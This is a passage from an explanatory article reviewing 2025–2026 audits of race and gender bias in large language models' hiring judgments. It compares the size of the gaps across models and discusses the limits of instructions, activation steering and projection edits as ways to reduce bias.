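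These experiments also measure only one kind of fairness. Like the counterfactual score, they test what happens when the signals of race and gender change and the rest of the résumé stays the same. They cannot measure true positive rates, because there is no record of who would have been a good hire. Real résumés from men and women also differ in content, so equal treatment of identical résumés does not guarantee equal error rates on real ones.

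### Audits and objections since 2025

Other researchers have found bias in the same direction, though usually with smaller gaps. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect this comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases.

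*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications with distinctively Black or white names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every model from 2024 onwards either favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant difference. The apparent reversal after 2023 depends on the result from a single older model. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, favouring women by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture or tell the model to be selective, which may be why the gaps are smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found.

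In the same data, Llama-3.1-8B reached different decisions on 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. Some of the differences may be reactions to particular names rather than to race. The edited model may therefore still have reached different decisions on many pairs, even though the gap was below 1 point after affine editing.

A commenter on a LessWrong post about the hiring study objected that developers may have intended the preference for Black and female candidates, but one of the study's instructions explicitly prohibited both favouring historically disadvantaged groups and discriminating against them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that instructions were unreliable. Asking two models not to discriminate, or to ignore race and gender, only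 partly reduced their preferences, and in some cases a model began to disfavour a group it had favoured.

A model can also make equal decisions about groups that it represents differently internally. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an expertise direction by subtracting the average activation for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for statements of long experience. They report that mentioning a user's race or gender shifted activations along this direction even when the reading level of the answers hardly changed, although the caption of their main figure reports no significant differences by race or gender. Adding the direction to Gemma-2-2B's activations raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. The direction can therefore influence hiring, but the experiment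 does not show that the much subtler effect of a name does.

*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against projection in large language models. The researchers studied models that recommend books and films. They computed the difference between the average activations for the two genders and projected it out at the five layers where it separated them best. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, this reduced the internal measure of bias but made the recommendations for men and women more different. The researchers suggest that the edit destabilised the models' output. The unedited layers may also have reintroduced gender, and a list of recommendations leaves more room for erratic changes than a yes-or-no answer about an interview.
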